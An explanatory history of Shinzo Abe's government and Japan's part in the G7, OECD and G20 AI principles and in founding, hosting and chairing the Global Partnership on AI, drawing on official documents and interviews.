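# Shinzo Abe's government and Japan's founding role in the Global Partnership on AI

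## The AI principles agreed under Abe's G20 presidency in 2019

The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) brings governments and experts together to work on responsible artificial intelligence. Japan was one of its 15 founding members when it began on 15 June 2020, three months before Shinzo Abe left office as prime minister. Japan hosted the GPAI summit in Tokyo in November 2022. The GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center, which gives the experts staff and research help, opened on 1 July 2024. The 2022 date given in some sources comes from confusing it with the summit.

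In 2019, a year before GPAI began, Japan chaired the G20 and its members agreed on a set of AI principles. The G20 then consisted of 19 large economies, including China, India, Russia and Saudi Arabia, and the European Union. It took the principles from a text by the OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), where governments compare policies and agree on common standards. Japan had been promoting principles of this kind since 2016 in the OECD and in the G7, a smaller group of rich democracies.

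### Society 5.0 and human-centric AI

Japanese officials speak of "human-centric AI" ("human-centred" or "human-centered" in other documents), meaning AI that serves people and respects their rights and dignity. The phrase draws on Society 5.0, a vision the government introduced in its Fifth Science and Technology Basic Plan in 2016. Wright (2023) explains in *The Development of AI Ethics in Japan* that this would be the fifth kind of society, after hunter-gatherer, agricultural, industrial and information societies. It would integrate digital systems with the physical world so closely that economic growth and the solution of social problems would advance together. Japan had in mind problems such as its ageing population, labour shortage and rural depopulation.

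On 29 March 2019 the government released its *Social Principles of Human-Centric AI*. A council of academics, company executives and other experts had drafted them, chaired by Osamu Sudoh of the University of Tokyo, with the Cabinet Office as secretariat. The document derives seven principles from the values of dignity, diversity and inclusion, and sustainability (Council for Social Principles of Human-centric AI, 2019).

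Under the human-centric principle, AI must not infringe rights guaranteed by the constitution and international standards, and people must decide for themselves how to use it. The education principle calls for schooling that lets anyone learn the basics of AI, mathematics and data science. Privacy and security have a principle each. Under the principle of fair competition, a country or company that holds most of the world's AI resources should not exploit that position to collect data unfairly, and a dominant country should not infringe the sovereignty of others. The principle of fairness, accountability and transparency covers unjustified discrimination, which it rules out, and explanations, which should suit the case. The remaining principle, innovation, includes research across borders and the removal of regulatory obstacles.

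The council addressed these principles to society as a whole, and especially to legislators and administrators. Developers and businesses were to write more detailed rules of their own. The council wanted an international consensus on those rules soon, "in a non-regulatory, non-binding framework", and it wanted Japan to lead the discussion.

The need for foreign acceptance also shaped the content. A council member told Wright that the group had considered a principle against military uses of AI, in line with Article 9 of the constitution, which renounces war. Most members hesitated to make such a political statement, and the council dropped it to keep international agreement possible. The same member described the whole text as a balancing act between the United States and China, and saw no specifically Japanese values in it. Wright criticises the principles for having no means of enforcement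 and calls them "ethics-washing", the use of ethical language in place of change. This criticism concerns how much the principles changed practice in Japan, but it also helps explain why other governments could so readily accept similar language, which committed them to little.

### The communications ministry in the G7 and the OECD, 2016 to 2018

Japan's diplomacy on AI principles began at the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) and predates the council by almost three years. In April 2016 the ministry hosted the G7's ministers for information and communication technology in Takamatsu for their first meeting in 21 years. The minister, Sanae Takaichi, presented eight principles for AI development, including human control of AI networks and respect for dignity and privacy (The Japan Times, 2016). At the closing press conference she proposed that the G7 lead the work on such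 principles with the OECD and other international organisations, according to the transcript, *G7 ICT Ministers' Meeting in Takamatsu, Kagawa Joint Press Conference* (MIC, 2016). The other ministers agreed, according to *Towards AI Network Society* by the MIC official Tsuchiya (2018), and the framework was to be non-regulatory and non-binding from the outset.

MIC then set up an expert group, the Conference toward AI Network Society, which in July 2017 produced draft guidelines for AI research and development. The draft had nine principles, up from eight. The guidelines were explicitly "for International Discussions", according to *Release of the Report 2017 of the Conference toward AI Network Society* (Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, 2017). In September 2017 the G7 ministers, meeting in Turin, adopted the phrase "human-centric A.I." and mentioned the Japanese guidelines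 in an annex. A month later the OECD and MIC held a two-day conference on AI policy in Paris. When the G7 held an AI conference in Canada in December 2018, Japan and Canada jointly led the accountability theme, according to *Overview of 2019 Report* (Conference toward AI Network Society, 2019).

Domestic rivalry played some part in this activity. One expert Wright interviewed attributed the odd term "AI network society" to a struggle between three ministries over which should "own" AI. It would belong to MIC if it was mainly a matter of networks, but to the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) if it was an industry. Both ministries later took Japan into GPAI.

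At home, Abe set up an AI Technology Strategy Council in April 2016, but the proposals to the G7 and the OECD came from Takaichi and MIC's officials and experts.

### The OECD Recommendation of May 2019

The OECD adopted its AI principles on 22 May 2019, in the *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). All 36 member countries signed up, and so did six partner countries. An OECD Recommendation has no legal force, but governments that adhere to one are expected to do their utmost to carry it out, and a member that does not intend to do so usually abstains. The text has two parts. The first contains five principles for everyone involved with AI, and above all for "AI actors", the people and organisations that play an active role in building, deploying or operating it:

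- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being. AI should bring benefits to people and the planet, for instance by extending human abilities, reducing inequality and protecting the environment.
- Human-centred values and fairness. AI actors should respect the rule of law, human rights and democratic values, and should keep safeguards in place, such as the possibility of a human decision.
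- Transparency and explainability. People should know when they are dealing with an AI system. Those whom its output harms should receive enough plain information to challenge it.
- Robustness, security and safety. A system should work properly throughout its life, even under foreseeable misuse. AI actors should keep track of its data and decisions and manage the risks continuously.
- Accountability. AI actors answer for the proper functioning of their systems and for the other four principles, each according to its role.

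The second part makes five recommendations to governments. The first four are to invest in AI research and open datasets, foster the infrastructure and data-sharing that AI needs, adapt regulation so that new systems can move from controlled testing into use, and prepare workers for the change. The fifth is to cooperate internationally by sharing AI knowledge through the OECD and other forums, promoting common technical standards, developing comparable measurements, and encouraging open initiatives that bring different countries, sectors and interest groups together to build lasting expertise on AI. Such initiatives closely resemble GPAI. The OECD's background note to the Recommendation already mentions the French and Canadian plan for an international panel on AI, from which GPAI grew.

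It is difficult to establish how much of the OECD text came from Japan. All three committee members whom Wright interviewed believed that the Japanese guidelines, which they had helped to write, had influenced it. The OECD's own account of the drafting singles out no country. It describes a group of more than 50 experts from governments, industry, trade unions, universities and civil society, who met four times between September 2018 and February 2019. The responsible OECD committee approved the final draft on 14 and 15 March 2019, two weeks before Japan released the Social Principles, so any influence must have come through MIC's earlier guidelines, through drafts or through Japanese participants in the talks. Similarities between the texts are weak evidence of Japanese influence, because the Japanese experts had themselves combined principles from American and other foreign sources. The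 safest conclusion is that MIC helped to put common AI principles on the agenda of the G7 and the OECD early on, and that many people contributed to the OECD's version.

The G20 worked from the 2019 wording of the OECD Recommendation. The OECD revised the Recommendation in November 2023 and May 2024 to cover more issues, including generative AI, disinformation and how to safely override systems that behave in undesired ways.

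### What the G20 ministers adopted at Tsukuba

Japan at first planned to call on the G20 to adopt Japan's own seven principles at the Osaka summit, according to a Nikkei report on the draft Social Principles that the Science & Technology Office Tokyo reposted as *Japan to hold companies accountable for AI decisions*. The G20 adopted the OECD's five instead. The published accounts don't give the reason, but the OECD text had an obvious advantage because 13 of the G20's 19 countries appear on the OECD's 2020 list of adherents. The other six (China, India, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa) could endorse the principles through the G20 without adhering to an OECD instrument.

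The G20's trade and digital economy ministers met in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June 2019. Three members of Abe's cabinet chaired the meeting: Hiroshige Seko (economy, trade and industry), Masatoshi Ishida (internal affairs and communications) and Taro Kono (foreign affairs). The G20 had never agreed on AI principles before, as the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (2019) noted in its newsletter, *Result of the G20 Ibaraki-Tsukuba Ministerial Meeting on Trade and Digital Economy*. In their *Ministerial Statement on Trade and Digital Economy* (G20, 2019), the ministers committed to a "human-centered approach to AI" and annexed the G20 AI Principles, which they called non-binding. They also shared "the notion of a human-centered future society", which Japan promotes as Society 5.0.

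The annex reproduces both parts of the OECD text almost word for word, but leaves out the definitions, the formal call on adhering governments to implement the text, and the arrangements for monitoring. It also adds an opening sentence in which the G20 "supports" the five principles and "takes note of" the five recommendations to governments. In diplomatic usage, to take note of something is to acknowledge it without endorsing it.

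By June 2019 the whole G20, including China and Russia, had backed a set of values for AI, but it had not endorsed the recommendation that governments build joint initiatives to put those values into practice. This matters for GPAI, which was such an initiative. Elsewhere in their statement, the ministers promised to "strive for international cooperation" and to share information through an existing G20 repository of digital policies, but they proposed no new body. Governments that wanted one could cite the G20 for its principles, but they had to rely on the OECD Recommendation or an agreement among themselves for a mandate to cooperate.

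The ministers' reasons for treating the two parts differently are not on record. One likely reason is that the principles mostly concern people who build and run AI systems, while the recommendations cover how governments should spend money, regulate and work with one another, which is harder for governments to accept from an organisation they do not belong to. In July 2020, a month after GPAI began, the G20 digital ministers reaffirmed their support for the principles and grouped examples of national policy under the recommendations' headings, according to Digital Watch's *G20 Digital Ministers reiterate commitment to promoting human-centred AI*. G20 leaders reaffirmed the principles again in November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *G20 Leaders adopted Declaration in South Africa Summit*.

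### Abe at the Osaka summit

Abe chaired the leaders' summit in Osaka on 28 and 29 June 2019 and spoke about AI on the first day, in a session on innovation. *G20 Osaka Summit (Summary of Outcome)* (2019), the foreign ministry's account, covers his remarks on AI in one sentence, which says he stressed that trust is essential in applying AI and other advanced technologies and alluded to the importance of the G20 AI Principles. Because this is a paraphrase by his own government, it is good evidence of what he spoke about but poor evidence of his wording or emphasis. The next day, in paragraph 12 of their declaration (reproduced in the database The World and Japan, 2019), the leaders committed themselves to a human-centred approach to AI and said that they "welcome" the principles. They did not repeat the ministers' distinction between the principles and the recommendations, but the annex they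 welcomed still only took note of the recommendations.

Most of Abe's digital agenda at Osaka concerned data flows and trade rules. He used the name Data Free Flow with Trust for a regime in which useful non-personal data, such as medical or traffic data, would cross borders freely while personal data, intellectual property and security information stayed protected. On 28 June, he and other leaders launched the Osaka Track, a process for making international rules on electronic commerce, linked to talks at the World Trade Organization. The Japan Times (2019) reported that 24 countries signed the Osaka Track statement, but India, Indonesia and South Africa did not.

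Abe had set these priorities five months earlier in a speech at the World Economic Forum in Davos, which the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan (2019) published as *Toward a New Era of "Hope-Driven Economy"*. He wanted people to remember Osaka as the summit that started worldwide data governance. He mentioned AI once, alongside robotics and the internet of things, as a means of achieving Society 5.0, and said nothing about AI principles.

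## How GPAI was formed and how Japan joined

Canada and France worked through the G7 to create an international body on AI, and had been planning it for a year when the G20 ministers adopted their AI principles in June 2019. Japan took an interest early but was still outside the negotiations in November 2019. It became a founding member in June 2020.

### From study group to International Panel

Canada and France announced their plan in June 2018, shortly before a G7 summit in Canada. The *Canada-France Statement on Artificial Intelligence*, published by Global Affairs Canada, called for an "international study group" of government experts and specialists from science, industry and civil society. The group would work independently, follow the development of AI, identify its consequences, and share research results and best practices. A task force had until the end of the year to propose how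 to set up and run the group. The two governments wanted "human-centric" AI grounded in "human rights, inclusion, diversity, innovation and economic growth". GPAI's founders used the same five terms, in the same order, two years later.

In December 2018, at the G7's AI conference in Canada, the two governments gave the project a mandate and named it the International Panel on Artificial Intelligence. According to Simonite (2020), in *The World Has a Plan to Rein in AI*, they modeled it on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN body that assesses climate research for governments.

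On 16 May 2019, after the G7's digital ministers had met in Paris, Navdeep Bains, the Canadian innovation minister, and Cédric O, the French secretary of state for digital affairs, published a draft declaration for the panel. It had ten shared values, including a human-centric approach and the protection of democratic institutions. Germany, Italy, India, Japan, the United Kingdom, New Zealand and the European Union had sent "expressions of interest", according to the Government of Canada's *Canada and France work with international community to support responsible use* (2019). The United States was the only G7 member missing.

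This is good evidence that Japan was interested in the panel, but not that Japan supported it. Canada and France promised the interested governments further discussions on the design, and none of those governments had yet committed to anything.

### Abe, Macron and the Biarritz summit

Emmanuel Macron, the French president, visited Japan on 26 and 27 June 2019 at Abe's invitation, just before the Osaka summit. The two countries issued a roadmap for cooperation up to 2023, published by the Ministry of Foreign Affairs of Japan as *Feuille de route sur la coopération franco-japonaise pour ouvrir de nouveaux horizons* (2019). In it, they agreed only to exchange views before the creation of the panel, an international group of AI experts listed under its French abbreviation, G2IA. Other items in the same list were firmer commitments, such as promoting investment in high-quality infrastructure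 or working to improve global health. The two countries also went further on AI research, agreeing to promote joint work between Japan's National Institute of Advanced Industrial Science and Technology and the French institute Inria.

Canada and France had intended to launch the panel formally at the G7 summit in Biarritz, which Macron hosted in August 2019. On the last day, 26 August, Macron and the Canadian prime minister, Justin Trudeau, presented the project under its new name, the Global Partnership on AI. The two countries were still negotiating the blueprint three months later, so *2019 G7 Biarritz Summit Final Compliance Report* (Byrd 2020), an assessment by the G7 Research Group at the University of Toronto, goes too far in saying that they "established" the partnership on 26 August with several other countries and the OECD.

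The G7 as a whole was more cautious. In the summit's digital strategy, the members promised to "continue to explore ways to advance our work on AI", to share research results and best practices, and to bring together international AI initiatives. Much of this wording comes from the Canada-France statement of 2018, but the members named no new organisation. At Biarritz, Japan therefore endorsed the study group's purpose without promising to join a body that would carry it out.

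Byrd gave every G7 member full marks for keeping this commitment. Japan's entry lists work with UNESCO (the UN's educational, scientific and cultural organisation) on AI in Africa, a workshop with the United Kingdom, a policy dialogue with the United States, and research funding. It contains nothing on GPAI before 28 May 2020. The researchers relied on public announcements, so they could have missed quiet diplomacy, but a government leading the project would probably have left some public record.

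### Japan outside the drafting of late 2019

Koichi Akaishi, Japan's vice minister for innovation policy, gave the clearest statement of the country's position in Science|Business' *France and Canada move forward with plans for global AI expert council* (2019), published on 19 November. He told the reporter that Japan was "not yet" taking part in the negotiations because the idea was not clear enough, but that it might join if the idea became clearer. He also mentioned UNESCO as a possible forum, since its members come from all over the world.

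Akaishi's answer is consistent with the interest Japan had expressed in May. It also limits how much Japan could have influenced GPAI's design. According to Science|Business, the negotiators up to that point had been mainly French and Canadian officials. Their blueprint already had working groups on responsible AI, data governance, the future of work, and innovation and commercialisation. It placed the secretariat at the OECD and the supporting centres in Montreal and Paris, and Canada had offered to host a conference in late 2020. The founding statement of June 2020 includes all of these features.

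Japan's position seems to have changed soon afterwards. Cédric O told Wired that there was "a common consensus but for one country", the United States. The quotation comes from the text of Simonite's January 2020 article circulated by Rijksoverheid, the Dutch government's information service. If O was speaking of the G7, Japan had by then dropped any reservations. But O was promoting the project and had reason to present the Americans as isolated, and a government can be part of a consensus by not objecting.

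### The American refusal and reversal

The Trump administration objected that too much attention to regulation would hold back American innovation. Canada and France had proposed less than it feared, since GPAI's advice would not be legally binding and it would have no power over private companies. Cédric O, France's digital minister, argued that democracies needed common rules if they did not want a "Chinese model" of AI, in which the state uses the technology to control its population.

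The United States announced its reversal on 28 May 2020. Michael Kratsios, the White House's chief technology officer, gave the Associated Press two reasons, in an article that Manufacturing Business Technology reprinted as *US Joins International AI Panel*. The first was China, which he accused of "twisting technology" against civil liberties. He also said that Chinese companies were trying to shape UN standards on facial recognition and surveillance. The second reason was a change in GPAI's scope after a year of negotiation. Kratsios said American officials had worked hard to make clear that it would "not be a standard-setting or policy-making body".

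The founding texts are consistent with this account. In May 2019 Canada described the panel as a way to coordinate "AI policy development", but in June 2020 the founders assigned policy leadership to the OECD and asked GPAI to supply research and evidence. Their joint statement did not explicitly bar GPAI from setting standards or making policy, so Kratsios's interview remains the main evidence that this was an American condition. It is also unclear how much Canada and France conceded, since they had proposed a study group in 2018, not a regulator.

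The result suited Japan, which had wanted a non-regulatory, non-binding framework since the Takamatsu meeting in 2016. But there is no sign that Japan negotiated the limit or persuaded the Americans.

### Why some reports date the launch to 28 May 2020

The American reversal coincided with a video conference of the G7's science and technology ministers, which several news reports treated as GPAI's launch. The Associated Press wrote that the partnership had launched that Thursday. Three days later, Global Government Forum's *US abandons boycott of global AI partnership* (2020) described a formal launch on 28 May with the G7 countries as the initial members.

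The mistake comes from reading one item in the G7 (2020) ministers' declaration on COVID-19 out of context. The item begins "Launch the Global Partnership on AI", which looks like an announcement on its own, but it belongs to a list of things the ministers "intend to work collaboratively" to do. One contemporary report, circulated as Rijksoverheid's *G7 science ministers pledge to launch 'Global AI Partnership'*, correctly described a pledge in its headline. Byrd likewise distinguishes the 28 May agreement to launch the partnership from its official launch on 15 June.

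The declaration credits the idea for GPAI to Canada's 2018 and France's 2019 G7 presidencies, and includes the pandemic response in GPAI's initial focus.

Eighteen days later the 15 founding members issued GPAI's *Joint Statement from founding members of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). Australia, India, Mexico, New Zealand, Singapore, Slovenia and South Korea had joined the seven G7 countries and the European Union. The European Union was still completing its accession, and the founders had not quite finished setting up the secretariat at the OECD. Even so, 15 June is the right founding date, because the members first declared on that day that they had created GPAI.

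### The decision by MIC and METI

Japan announced its membership the next day. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) wrote in *Establishment of GPAI and Participation* (2020) that it and the Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) "have decided to participate". MIC said it would use its participation to keep contributing to international discussions on implementing the G20 AI Principles agreed at Tsukuba.

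The ministers in charge were Sanae Takaichi at MIC and Hiroshi Kajiyama at METI. Cabinet-level minutes of 26 June 2020 list both under those titles (Cabinet Office (内閣府), *第７回統合イノベーション戦略推進会議議事録*, 2020). Naokazu Takemoto was the minister for science and technology policy, the field covered by the G7 declaration. Takaichi had also headed MIC in 2016, when Japan proposed AI principles to the G7, and became prime minister in October 2025. In a March 2026 message to an international meeting, *広島 AI プロセス・フレンズグループ第２回対面会合 高市総理メッセージ* (高市 2026), she recalled the 2016 proposal and then discussed the Hiroshima AI Process, the G7's work on rules for advanced AI that Japan began in 2023.

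In June 2020, in slides for a review of the government's AI strategy, MIC (総務省 2020) committed with METI to send experts to all of GPAI's working groups. MIC also planned to strengthen ties with the OECD, where it believed Japan had led the work on AI principles, and to lead the discussion in GPAI as well.

### Four texts compared

MIC's notice suggests that GPAI grew directly out of the Tsukuba meeting. This can be checked against the wording of the official texts. Yoichi Iida (飯田 2019), a MIC official who co-chaired the G20's digital economy task force, reproduced the English text of the G20 ministers' statement in *Ｇ２０茨城つくば貿易・デジタル経済大臣会合および大阪サミットの結果について*.

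| Text | Phrase used for AI | Values named | AI documents cited |
|---|---|---|---|
| G20 ministers' statement, June 2019 | "human-centered approach to AI" | Equality, justice, transparency and accountability, for digital society in general | OECD Recommendation; G20 AI Principles |
| G7 science ministers' declaration, 28 May 2020 | "responsible and human-centric development and use of AI" | Human rights, fundamental freedoms and "our shared democratic values" | None |
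| GPAI joint statement, 15 June 2020 | The same as the G7's | The same as the G7's | OECD Recommendation |
| MIC notice, 16 June 2020 | "human-centric" for GPAI, "human-centered" for the G20 | None | GPAI joint statement; G20 AI Principles |

The idea of human-centred AI appears in all four texts, but this doesn't show that GPAI took it from the G20. The founders copied the relevant sentence almost word for word from the G7 declaration and added a reference to the OECD. Canada and France had used "human-centric" in 2018, a year before Tsukuba, as had the G7 ministers in Turin in 2017. If Japan contributed to this wording, it more likely did so through the G7 than the G20.

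The G20 and GPAI texts look more alike in Japanese than in English. The G20's term is *ningen chūshin*, literally "human centre". MIC's provisional translation of GPAI's founding statement, *AIに関するグローパル・パートナーシップの設立メンバーによる共同ステートメント* (2020), uses a longer phrase built on the same two words for "human-centric". A Japanese official could easily have seen GPAI as a continuation of the G20's work.

The texts differ more in how they treat democratic values. The G20 annex calls for developers and operators of AI to respect these values, while in the G7 and GPAI texts the governments claim them as their own. China, Russia and Saudi Arabia could support the G20's wording more easily than a statement about "our shared democratic values".

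### Whether GPAI carried on the G20's commitments

Twelve of the G20's 20 members helped found GPAI: Australia, Canada, France, Germany, India, Italy, Japan, Mexico, South Korea, the United Kingdom, the United States and the European Union. Argentina, Brazil, China, Indonesia, Russia, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Turkey did not. The other founders, New Zealand, Singapore and Slovenia, were not G20 members, although Singapore had attended the Tsukuba meeting as a guest.

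Support for the OECD's principles doesn't explain which countries became founders. Argentina, Brazil and Turkey had adhered to the OECD Recommendation but were not founders, while India was a founder even though it had not adhered. The American argument about China helps explain China's absence but does little to explain Brazil's or South Africa's. The founders did invite other interested countries to work with them.

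The change in membership matters because G20 ministers had promised at Tsukuba to give "special attention" to including developing countries. They were responding to those countries' worries, reported by Iida (飯田), that AI would destroy jobs and widen inequality. GPAI's founders listed inclusion and diversity among their values, but most of them were rich countries and their statement did not mention developing countries.

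GPAI can still reasonably be seen as a continuation of the G20's work. The G20 ministers had said that they would work with "appropriate fora" on research, policy and information sharing, and through "other open and collaborative efforts", a description that fits GPAI. GPAI also worked from the OECD text that had supplied the G20's principles. A Japanese official could therefore see membership as a way of keeping the Tsukuba commitments, and MIC claimed no more than this in its notice.

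GPAI grew out of the G7, not the G20, and did not act on the G20's behalf. The Canadian and French plan was a year older than the G20 AI Principles, and the founders cited only the OECD. Slides from the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) trace GPAI to the Biarritz proposal and the G7's agreement of May 2020. The GPAI Tokyo Expert Support Center's *GPAI Tokyo Innovation Workshop 2025* (2025) also names G7 declarations as the background to the launch. The G20 meanwhile continued its own work, and State Minister Minoru Terada represented MIC at the digital ministers' meeting of July 2020, according to MIC's *Results of G20 Digital Economy Ministerial Meeting (Video Conference)* (2020).

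### How far Japan led

Science|Business wrote in 2019 that Japan, as chair of the G20, had been "instrumental in getting the show started". That is fair if "the show" means broad agreement on AI principles. The credit for GPAI itself belongs to Canada and France, which conceived it, drafted its structure and hosted its first two centres, while Japan waited to see whether the idea would become clear. Japan's plan to lead the discussion in GPAI was still an ambition when MIC wrote it down.

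Japan had a stronger position in the OECD. A MIC official had chaired its digital economy policy committee since January 2020, and MIC supported the organisation with staff and money, according to *ICT国際戦略の推進*, the international chapter of the 2020 white paper by MIC (総務省). The chapter follows Japan's work on AI from Takamatsu through the OECD to Tsukuba and Osaka. It leaves out GPAI, although it covers other events as late as July 2020, so MIC evidently did not yet regard GPAI as one of its main achievements.

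### Abe's personal part

Searches, including one in Japanese, found no statement by Abe on GPAI. His roadmap with Macron links his government to the project a year before the launch, but only through the promise to exchange views.

Akaishi gave some indication of what Abe wanted instead when he told Science|Business in November 2019 that the prime minister "wants to talk about security and privacy", and that the free flow of data with trust could be the basis for an international convention on AI principles. This account is second-hand, and the convention may not have been Abe's own idea, but it fits his emphasis on data at Davos and Osaka. A convention would have been very different from GPAI, since the word usually means a binding treaty.

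The decision to join appears in the official record as the work of two ministries. This is normal for a matter of this size and does not prove that Abe's office had no say. The minutes of a cabinet-level meeting on 26 June 2020, eleven days after the launch, also do not show whether it did. Yoshihide Suga, the chief cabinet secretary, chaired the meeting, and Abe is not listed as present. The ministers reviewed the AI strategy without mentioning GPAI, but they covered six items in 20 minutes.

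Abe announced on 28 August 2020 that he would resign because of ill health. Suga succeeded him on 16 September, three months before GPAI's experts were due to hold their first plenary.

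## How GPAI worked and what Japan did as host and chair

Almost everything Japan did in GPAI took place under Abe's successors. Japanese experts joined the working groups in 2020. In November 2022 Japan hosted the annual summit and took over the chair for a year. The chair had limited influence, because governments chose the subjects of GPAI's work but independent experts carried it out.

### The working parts

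Governments set out this division of labour in GPAI's *Terms of Reference* (2022). Ministers approved a revised version in Tokyo, and it applied until GPAI merged its work with the OECD's in July 2024. GPAI had six main parts:

- The council consisted of all member governments and had the final say. Ministers met once a year, and officials met three times a year as the Executive Council. Three countries led it, as incoming, lead and outgoing chair.
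- The steering committee had six seats for governments and six for experts. The chair of the council and the chair of the experts' group ran it together.
- The Multistakeholder Expert Group contained all of GPAI's experts, who came from science, industry, trade unions, civil society and international organisations. Each government could nominate three, and other specialists could apply. The Executive Council appointed them for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their countries.
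- Four working groups of these experts carried out the projects.
- The secretariat at the OECD organised the governments' meetings and stayed out of the substance of the experts' work.
- The support centres each looked after two working groups. Paris had those on the future of work and on innovation and commercialisation, and Montreal had those on responsible AI and data governance.

### From a theme to a report

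GPAI began each year's work by choosing themes. The experts suggested some, the incoming chair drew up a proposal after consulting the other two chairs, and the ministers approved the final list. The working groups then proposed projects. The steering committee combined these into a yearly work plan and sent it to the Executive Council for approval.

For each project, the working group chose at least three experts as leads. The leads had to show governments their drafts or progress reports and invite comments, but only the leads had to approve the final report, and the experts alone were responsible for it. The whole experts' group reviewed the report before it went to the ministers, who discussed it and could issue recommendations based on it.

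A project on AI in the workplace illustrates the process. The future of work group had 27 experts from 15 countries when its co-chairs introduced it in 2020. The group planned to start by collecting real cases of AI in companies (Harayama and Bauer, *An introduction to the Global Partnership on AI's work on the future of work*). This became the "Observation Platform of AI at the Workplace", for which interviewers around the world asked companies how work was changing. In Japan, students conducted the interviews, according to the University of Tokyo's 2023 report on an event about the survey.

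The Japanese team joined the project in 2021 and published its first results in March 2022, in GPAI's *A Report and Recommendations from the Japan Survey*. According to its disclaimer, the recommendations are the team's own and do not represent the views of GPAI, the OECD or the two Japanese ministries in charge of GPAI, so not even the Japanese government was obliged to act on them.

### What governments could require of one another

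GPAI membership created no legally binding rights or obligations, so members could not require one another to adopt a report's advice or change a law. They had also agreed that GPAI would apply existing principles instead of developing high-level norms, and would not work on national defence. The secretariat's budget came from voluntary contributions, which members were expected to make in equal shares.

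Governments had more power over GPAI itself. The council could usually adopt a proposal over a member's objection by a two-thirds majority. Ministers could expel a member by the same majority if they found it had not kept its commitments. A single government could also stop a support centre from accepting significant outside funding or other support for a project.

### Japanese officials and experts

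The most senior Japanese office-holder was Yoichi Iida of the communications ministry (MIC). His GPAI profile page, *Yoichi Iida*, confirms that he co-chaired the steering committee but gives no dates. The government co-chair came from the country leading the council, so his term probably matched Japan's, from November 2022 to December 2023.

Iida had worked on AI principles since 2016, when he chaired the G7 working group that proposed discussing them internationally. He then helped lead the G20's task force and later chaired the OECD's digital economy policy committee. His career is better evidence of continuity between Tsukuba and GPAI than the similar wording of the official texts is.

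Yuko Harayama, then an executive director of the Japanese research institute RIKEN, co-chaired the future of work group in 2020–2021, according to her foreword to a later survey report published by GPAI (2023). Arisa Ema of the University of Tokyo and RIKEN was also a member, and the Ema Laboratory served as a secretariat from 2021 to 2024 as part of her role. Osamu Sudoh, who had chaired the council that drafted Japan's Social Principles of Human-Centric AI, also became a GPAI expert.

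### The Tokyo summit of November 2022

MIC and the industry ministry (METI) organised the summit at the Hotel Chinzanso Tokyo on 21 and 22 November 2022, when Fumio Kishida was prime minister. It was GPAI's third annual meeting and its first in Asia, according to METI's *GPAI Summit 2022 to be Held in Japan* (2022).

*GPAIサミット2022について* (2022), a slide summary of the summit from Japan's Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC), puts attendance at about 300 people in person and about 300 online, including delegations from 24 countries and the European Union. Yoshifumi Tsuge, a state minister at MIC, and Nagamine, a METI parliamentary vice-minister, opened the meeting. Tsuge thanked Canada and France for helping to create GPAI. Ayano Kunimitsu, MIC's parliamentary vice-minister, chaired the ministers' council the next day. The slides mention no speech by Kishida or a member of his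 cabinet.

The experts held their plenary on the first afternoon, and the steering committee met after the ministers on the second day. GPAI's experts organised 12 of the 21 side events, on subjects such as drug discovery and extreme weather. Japanese organisations held the other nine, including sessions on disaster risk and machine translation.

Japan's main contribution to the agenda was a fourth priority theme, the use of AI for a resilient society. The ministers added it to the existing themes of climate change, health and life sciences, and the effects of AI on human rights. They also approved the revised terms of reference, a budget and the work plan for 2023.

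### What the ministers declared

On Japan's initiative, the ministers adopted GPAI's first ministerial declaration. In its 13 points (GPAI, 2022), they reaffirmed their commitment to the OECD AI Principles and promised to protect and promote human-centred values and democracy. They opposed "unlawful and irresponsible use" of AI that conflicted with their shared values, but did not name specific uses or governments.

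They also welcomed Argentina, Senegal, Serbia and Turkey, which brought GPAI to 28 countries and the European Union. With these additions and Brazil, which had joined earlier, GPAI included 15 of the G20's 20 members at the time of the Osaka summit, up from 12 at its founding. This made it a more plausible successor to the G20's work than it had been in 2020.

The ministers welcomed further engagement from members to finance the secretariat and a proposed pooled fund for projects. The fund would have let several governments pay into one account at the OECD, from which the secretariat could support approved projects. But the ministers named no amount, deadline or contributor, and the Executive Council still had to write the fund's rules. GPAI's *2023 Ministerial Declaration* (2023) does not mention the fund.

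The ministers were also cautious about their experts' advice. They wrote that they "take note of" the recommendations, the phrase the G20 used in 2019 for the OECD's recommendations to governments. They encouraged governments to work closely with the experts but did not promise to follow their advice. The declaration committed members to values and to supporting GPAI's work in general, but left each free to decide what to do at home.

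### Japan's year as chair

In Tokyo, the ministers elected India as incoming chair and named Japan lead chair for 2023, though some Indian reports at the time said India had taken the chair immediately. Digital Watch's *GPAI*, a report on a session at the Internet Governance Forum in October 2023, still lists Japan as lead chair. India took over after the New Delhi summit of December 2023, where the ministers credited Japan with helping to make GPAI more diverse and inclusive.

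Japan also proposed a third support centre during its year as chair. The ministers approved it in December 2023, according to *Overview of GPAI*, a page by the National Institute of Information and Communications Technology (NICT), which houses the centre in Tokyo.

Members failed to settle GPAI's future that year. The agreement between Canada, France and the OECD on hosting the secretariat was due to end in December 2023. Talks on a replacement failed, and members extended the agreement by six months. GPAI's concept note on the later merger does not explain why the talks failed (GPAI 2024), so it is impossible to tell whether the chair could have prevented the failure.

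### Criticism of GPAI

The most detailed published criticism is Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI* (2024), by Andrew Wyckoff, a former director of science, technology and innovation at the OECD. He argues that Canada and France had wanted an independent institution under their own leadership. Because their centres organised all the substantive work, other members felt they had little control over it.

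This arrangement also made funding difficult. Governments can contribute to an international organisation fairly easily, but find it nearly impossible to give money to another government's institute. GPAI had attracted members by promising that contributions would be small or voluntary, and the resulting uncertainty led to frequent staff turnover. Wyckoff estimates that a new international body needs at least five to seven million dollars a year, guaranteed for five years. Before the merger, each GPAI member contributed EUR 54,000 a year to the secretariat, or about EUR 1.6 million in total if all 29 paid. GPAI's whole budget was larger, because Canada and France funded their centres separately.

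Wyckoff considers GPAI's unclear mission its most fundamental problem. Many experts thought they would make policy recommendations, while the United States and some large European countries wanted practical tools for carrying out policies made elsewhere. He writes that this frustrated the experts and led to "a dearth of useful outputs". Meanwhile, the OECD's own expert network produced a definition of AI, a way of classifying AI systems and a project to track AI incidents, which left GPAI with less to do.

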